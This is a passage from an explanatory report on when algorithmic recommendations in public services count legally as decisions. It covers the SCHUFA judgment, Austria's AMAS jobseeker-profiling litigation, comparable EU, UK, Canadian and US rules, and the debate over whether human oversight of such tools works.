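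Agencies can reduce the advantage informed people have by asking everyone for their preferences, as Re:Match did, instead of waiting for people to object. They also need to tell people about the options. Under the method with a floor, a family that knows nothing about the available towns may list no preferences and end up with whatever the others leave. Acharya and colleagues suggest showing families their predicted outcomes in each place before they choose. In their data, the places families seemed to prefer were almost unrelated to where they were likely to find work, so this information might lead some to choose differently and reduce the conflict between choice and employment.

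The lower total includes only what the tool predicts. It leaves out reasons such as family A's grandmother in X, which the agency may learn of only through a refusal. The refusal doesn't prove that A's reason outweighs B's loss, but it gives the agency grounds to ask why A refused.

A floor limits how much predicted employment an agency gives up to let families choose. The right level depends partly on how much the agency trusts the predictions. If the tool often misjudges families' prospects, the real difference between totals of 1.35 and 1.20 may be smaller than predicted, and the agency has less reason to deny A its choice.

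## When does the law treat a recommendation as a decision?

An agency may let people refuse a recommendation as a matter of good policy, but in the European Union the law may also require it to. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts the decisions that computers may make about people. For years it was unclear how far this restriction covers tools that only advise officials. Austria's employment service won a five-year legal dispute over the question, but its tool no longer existed by then.

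### "Based solely on automated processing"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may automate such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, she explicitly consents, or a law authorises it and protects her interests. She must then be able to get a human to intervene, give her view and contest the decision.

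The word "solely" seems to make the rule easy to avoid. An agency could have an official click "accept" on every recommendation, then argue that a person made each decision. A company could sell its scores and say that its customers decide.

SCHUFA, a German company that rates people's creditworthiness, made the second argument. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

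The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected this argument in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. The Court said that Article 22 applies if there is a decision, if it rests solely on automated processing, and if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It held that the score could itself be the decision. A computer had calculated the score without human help, and it affected the woman significantly because lenders relied on it so heavily.

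The test concerns a credit agency that automatically calculates, from someone's personal data, how likely she is to meet future payments. Calculating that probability is itself automated decision-making if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with her, even if the third party issues the refusal.

The judges worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, because it had not made a decision. The bank might have to explain the refusal but could not, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates the score.

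The English wording of the test leaves some doubt about how much reliance is enough. An official who studies a score closely could be said to "draw strongly" on it, yet still decide against it half the time. The case was in German, and in the German version the test is whether the contract depends *maßgeblich*, or decisively, on the score. Elsewhere in the English version, the Court refers to a score that plays a "determining role". The stricter reading, that the score must be decisive, therefore seems better.

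The Court did not have to define how much reliance is decisive, because it accepted the German court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the judgment depends heavily on this finding. Like an adherence rate, the finding does not show that the score caused the refusals, since banks might have refused many of these applicants anyway because of their income or debts.

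The judgment also makes Article 22 stronger than an ordinary opt-out. The CJEU held that the article is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person never invokes it. This matters because most people stay with a default, even one that suits them badly.

### Austria's ban on a tool for jobseekers

The SCHUFA case involved two separate companies, but in public services the same agency often runs the tool and makes the decision. Austria's courts had to work out what the judgment meant for the country's employment service, the AMS.

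From 2016, the AMS developed the Labour Market Opportunities Assistance System (AMAS), a profiling tool that estimated the probability that a jobseeker would be in work for a certain number of days within a set period. The Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) judgment in the case, *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), lists ten inputs, including age group, gender, education, health impairments, care responsibilities and earlier career. The tool did not factor in motivation, addiction, debt or housing.

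AMAS used the estimate to sort jobseekers into groups with high, medium and low prospects. The AMS planned to spend most on the middle group, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. People in the low group could still get 90 to 95 per cent of the support measures, but not expensive specialist training, PPC Land reports. An adviser would discuss the result with the jobseeker and make the final decision on the group. If the jobseeker disagreed, the adviser had to record the disagreement.

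The AMS began piloting the tool at the end of 2018 and planned to require advisers nationwide to use it from 1 January 2021. In August 2020, Austria's data protection authority banned the tool from that date unless the AMS had a suitable legal basis by then.

The authority's first main reason was that profiling produces new information about a person, so a law must expressly allow it, and the employment service's general powers were not specific enough. The second was that it considered AMAS an automated decision under Article 22. It accepted that internal guidelines gave advisers the last word, but said that they did not bind the agency and that nobody outside could enforce them. In some cases, an adviser might base the decision on the profile alone.

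The Federal Administrative Court, which hears appeals against the authority's decisions, overturned the ban in December 2020. It held that the law already allowed the AMS to use this data to assess jobseekers' prospects, whether a person or a computer made the assessment. In its view, Article 22 covered only decisions made without any human intervention, and the guidelines clearly required advisers to discuss each result before deciding.

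The authority had also warned that advisers had less time for each meeting and might routinely adopt the tool's results. The court replied that whether a type of data processing is lawful is a separate question from whether the agency makes sure that staff use it properly, and that it did not have to consider the second question. On that approach, an agency could satisfy Article 22 by giving staff good instructions, even if they had no time to follow them.

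### Why the final say was not enough

The data protection authority appealed. The Supreme Administrative Court waited for the SCHUFA judgment and set aside the lower court's decision two weeks later.

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof agreed with the AMS on part of the case. The law described the agency's task and the permitted data clearly enough that the AMS could process the data without a statute naming AMAS. But Article 22 was a separate issue, and the lower court had made a mistake on it. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof pointed out that the bank in the SCHUFA case also had the final say over the loan, so an adviser's final say could not, by itself, keep AMAS outside Article 22.

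The court also distinguished between a tool that is the only basis for a decision and one that is the decisive basis. It accepted that training and guidelines might show that advisers considered other factors too, but AMAS could still be decisive. Suppose an adviser interviews 100 jobseekers, asks each about debts and housing, and then looks at the AMAS group. If a different AMAS result would have changed her choice of group for 90 of them, AMAS is decisive in most cases despite her interviews. If it would have changed her choice for only ten, she is mostly deciding for herself.

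The lower court had not established which other factors advisers considered or how much weight those factors had, so the Supreme Administrative Court sent the case back and ordered an oral hearing. If the tool was decisive, it was illegal without a law that authorised automated decisions and protected jobseekers. The court saw no such provision in the statute of the employment service (AMS).

One of the CJEU's reasons does not fit AMAS very well. SCHUFA held the information and the bank made the decision, which left the applicant with nobody to ask about the score. The AMS both held the information and made the decision, so a jobseeker could have asked it. The Austrian judges still applied the SCHUFA test, which seems right because the risk that an official merely passes on a score is just as real inside a single agency.

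### The evidence of discretion

On 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS a second time. According to PPC Land, it accepted the following evidence that advisers really decided:

- Advisers always interviewed the jobseeker before assessing her prospects.
- The AMS trained them to look for things the tool missed, such as motivation, debts and detailed qualifications.
- They could change the tool's result, and had to if their own assessment differed.
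- The software could not overwrite a change that an adviser had made.
- Advisers could read an explanation of each result, and each regional office had someone who would check a result they doubted.
- Offices monitored how often advisers made changes, so that managers could step in if somebody routinely accepted the tool's results.
- Jobseekers could complain to an ombudsman in each office.

The court concluded that the advisers' involvement was substantive and that nothing indicated they would treat AMAS as the decisive factor despite these rules.

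This standard is stricter than the one the same court applied in 2020, when the guidelines and advisers' final say were enough. Some of the safeguards are also unusual. The AMS monitored overrides to catch advisers who departed from the tool too rarely, rather than too often. The protected corrections and the person available to check doubtful results would have made it easier for advisers to disagree with the tool.

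But everything on the list is a feature of the procedure. It shows that an adviser could have reached a different outcome, but whether a recommendation is optional also depends on how advisers behave. The Supreme Administrative Court had also asked how much the outcome depended on the tool. Polish caseworkers, too, could change a profile after an interview, but they rarely did. Austria's safeguards were better than Poland's and might have led to a different result, but advisers never used them nationwide.

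The court was therefore judging a plan and a pilot. It found no sign of uncritical reliance, but that finding would be more reassuring if thousands of advisers had used AMAS for several years under a normal workload. The ruling is best read to mean that using a tool with these safeguards need not count as automated decision-making. An agency that copied the safeguards on paper and then halved its interview times could not safely rely on the ruling.

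The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool* reports that Johannes Kopf, the head of the AMS, ruled out reviving AMAS after the victory because too much time had passed. He said that one would probably use AI today instead of the regression calculations behind the tool. He also said that the agency had to delete everything connected with AMAS in autumn 2020 because the ban also covered storing and processing the data. The deletion destroyed development work worth about 2.5 million euros.

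Kopf ran the agency that did the deleting, so his account is more credible than others that give a different impression. PPC Land writes that the AMS continued its voluntary pilot until the courts had clarified the law, and Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) says that the decision supports the tool's continued use. Eurofound also notes that the court allowed no ordinary appeal, so the data protection authority could file only an extraordinary one.

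If the pilot's records included how often advisers changed the tool's results, the AMS also destroyed some of the best available evidence when it deleted them, three years before the Supreme Administrative Court asked for it.

### What a person can ask once a score is a decision

If a score counts as an automated decision, the person affected can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained this phrase in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit-rating company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit check.

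The Court held that the company must explain to the customer, in a form she can understand, which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough. The company could instead tell her how much the result would have changed with different data. If it claims the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against hers.

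A jobseeker who learns how different data would have changed her result has something to check in her own record. The same information would help a refugee family less if a matching tool had assigned their best town to another family.

The GDPR guarantees this explanation only for automated decisions under Article 22. After the 2025 ruling, an Austrian jobseeker could not have relied on it to learn how AMAS had scored her, because the court found that her adviser was free to disagree with the score. The agency's own rules did require advisers to explain their reasoning, but an adviser who follows a score without fully understanding it cannot explain much.

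The EU's AI Act narrows this gap. It gives people a right to a clear explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision that significantly affects them, even if the decision was not fully automated.

### Where other laws draw the line

The AI Act lists uses of AI that count as high-risk, including tools that public authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services. A listed tool can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. The Act's examples include tools that perform a narrow procedural task or do preparatory work for a human assessment.

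Leaving the final decision to an official usually doesn't qualify a tool for this exemption, because the exemption never covers a listed system that profiles people. A tool that scores jobseekers to determine which benefits they can receive would remain high-risk even if officials ignored half of its recommendations.

High-risk systems are allowed, subject to certain duties. The developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or reverse its output. The agency using it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For the listed uses, these duties now start in December 2027.

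Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can specify in regulations what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

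This wording covers the official who clicks "accept" without thinking. But the Act also reduces the consequences of failing the test. Organisations may generally automate significant decisions if they tell people, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A British jobseeker may therefore have to ask for a human review where an EU resident could expect the agency not to automate the decision.

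Canada's federal *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* avoids much of the argument over who decides because it covers technology that either assists or replaces the judgement of human decision-makers. A department therefore cannot avoid the directive by calling a system's output advice. It must rate the system's potential harm on a four-level scale. At the lower two levels, it may leave the decision to the system. At the upper two, people must be involved at specific points and a person must make the final decision. The weakness is that, at these upper levels, protecting people still depends on that final human decision.

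The most relevant US federal guidance is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions with a legal or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test and monitor such systems, train the staff who use them and offer people a way to appeal. The memorandum binds only federal agencies, so it does not apply to Kentucky's courts or Nevada's unemployment appeals.

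These tests can give different answers in the same case. Suppose a caseworker interviews a jobseeker for ten minutes and then accepts the category on her screen, as she does 97 times out of 100:

| Rule | What matters | Would it cover this tool? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Whether the outcome depends decisively on the score | Only if she would often have chosen differently without it |
| UK Act of 2025 | Whether her involvement is meaningful | Depends on what she does with the interview |
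| EU AI Act | Whether an AI system on the high-risk list profiles people | Yes, if its use is on the list |
| Canadian directive | Whether the system assists or replaces her judgement | Yes |
| US memorandum | Whether the output is a principal basis for the decision | Probably |

The first two tests require evidence about how the caseworker decides, which an agency may not have and a jobseeker almost certainly doesn't. The AI Act and the Canadian directive depend mostly on what the tool is for, which is much easier to establish. But they impose some of the same duties on a tool that nobody follows as on one that settles nearly every case.

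The EU may also change Article 22. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package, according to the Datenschutzbehörde's *Newsletter Nr. 3/2025* (2025). The draft would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of cases in which organisations may make them. It would also clarify that automation can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken the decision. That would mainly help lenders and other businesses. An employment service does not usually assign people to courses under a contract, so it would still need a law or the jobseeker's consent, and the dispute over the word "solely" would continue.

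### When a compulsory tool becomes a rule

All of these laws concern how a tool affects one person's case. Under American administrative law, a challenger can instead argue that the tool itself is a rule. Federal agencies must usually publish a proposed rule, invite public comments and respond to them before the rule takes effect. They can skip these steps for general statements of policy and for internal procedures.

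Whether the law treats a recommendation as a decision depends partly on whether officials can depart from it. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), a federal appeals court held that guidance can be binding in practice if an agency treats it as controlling in the field, whatever the agency calls it. The same reasoning applies readily to software. If examiners must use a program that leaves no room for a lawful argument, as Talbert claims of the American disability-benefits software eCAT, the program arguably functions as a rule. The agency could respond that it has only organised its own paperwork.

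A similar challenge succeeded in the Arkansas state courts. The state had let nurses use their judgement to set disabled people's hours of home care, then switched to an algorithm that fixed the hours. Recipients who lost hours sued, arguing that the state had not properly told the public about the change. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the new method. The algorithm openly replaced the nurses' discretion, so the case is easier than one about a tool that officials may formally override.

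Public consultation could catch problems that an individual appeal would miss. Poland's labour ministry changed, without announcing it, how many jobseekers its formula would put in each profile. A jobseeker who appealed might have shown that her answers were wrong, but she could hardly have discovered that the ministry had moved the cutoffs. A duty to consult would have made the change public before it affected anyone. Such a duty would also slow useful corrections, so an agency would need a quick way to fix faults such as the missing records in Allegheny County.

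### Can officials do what the law expects of them?

Most of these laws rely at some point on a person being able to spot and reject a bad recommendation. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) argues that this reliance is misplaced. It examines 41 policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and others required officials' involvement to be meaningful.

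Green argues that people generally cannot do the job these policies give them, because they defer to wrong advice and override good advice. He also thinks the policies do harm, because a nominal human check makes a flawed tool look safe and lets the agency blame the official when something goes wrong. He would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm for the task at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review that case before the agency adopted the tool.

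A good deal of evidence supports Green. Angelova and colleagues found that most of the bail judges they studied did worse than the tool when they overrode it. In the experiment with retired Dutch police officers, explanations did not help people tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Explicit warnings about over-reliance, like those the AI Act requires, may not change this.

But child-protection staff in Allegheny County were less likely to follow a score when a fault had made it wrong, and they had the family's records to compare with the score. This suggests that the ability Green doubts depends on working conditions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) takes this view, arguing that an overseer can be effective if she has the power to change the outcome, enough understanding of the system and the situation, control over her own conduct, and the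 right intentions. A law could require power and understanding much more easily than the right intentions.

Others reply that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, point out that people in such systems can also justify a decision, take responsibility for it and treat the person affected with dignity. A jobseeker may reasonably want to explain herself to someone even if that person predicts no better than the software. This is a fair argument against removing officials altogether, but it doesn't support an agency's claim that its officials make a tool safe, because listening to a jobseeker doesn't correct a wrong score.

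Green's demand for evidence before adoption is also hard to meet in practice, because an agency can't learn how its staff will use a tool until some of them use it. A limited pilot could solve this. If the AMS had hidden AMAS results in a random share of pilot cases, judges would have had figures on how decisive the tool was, as well as a description of the training.
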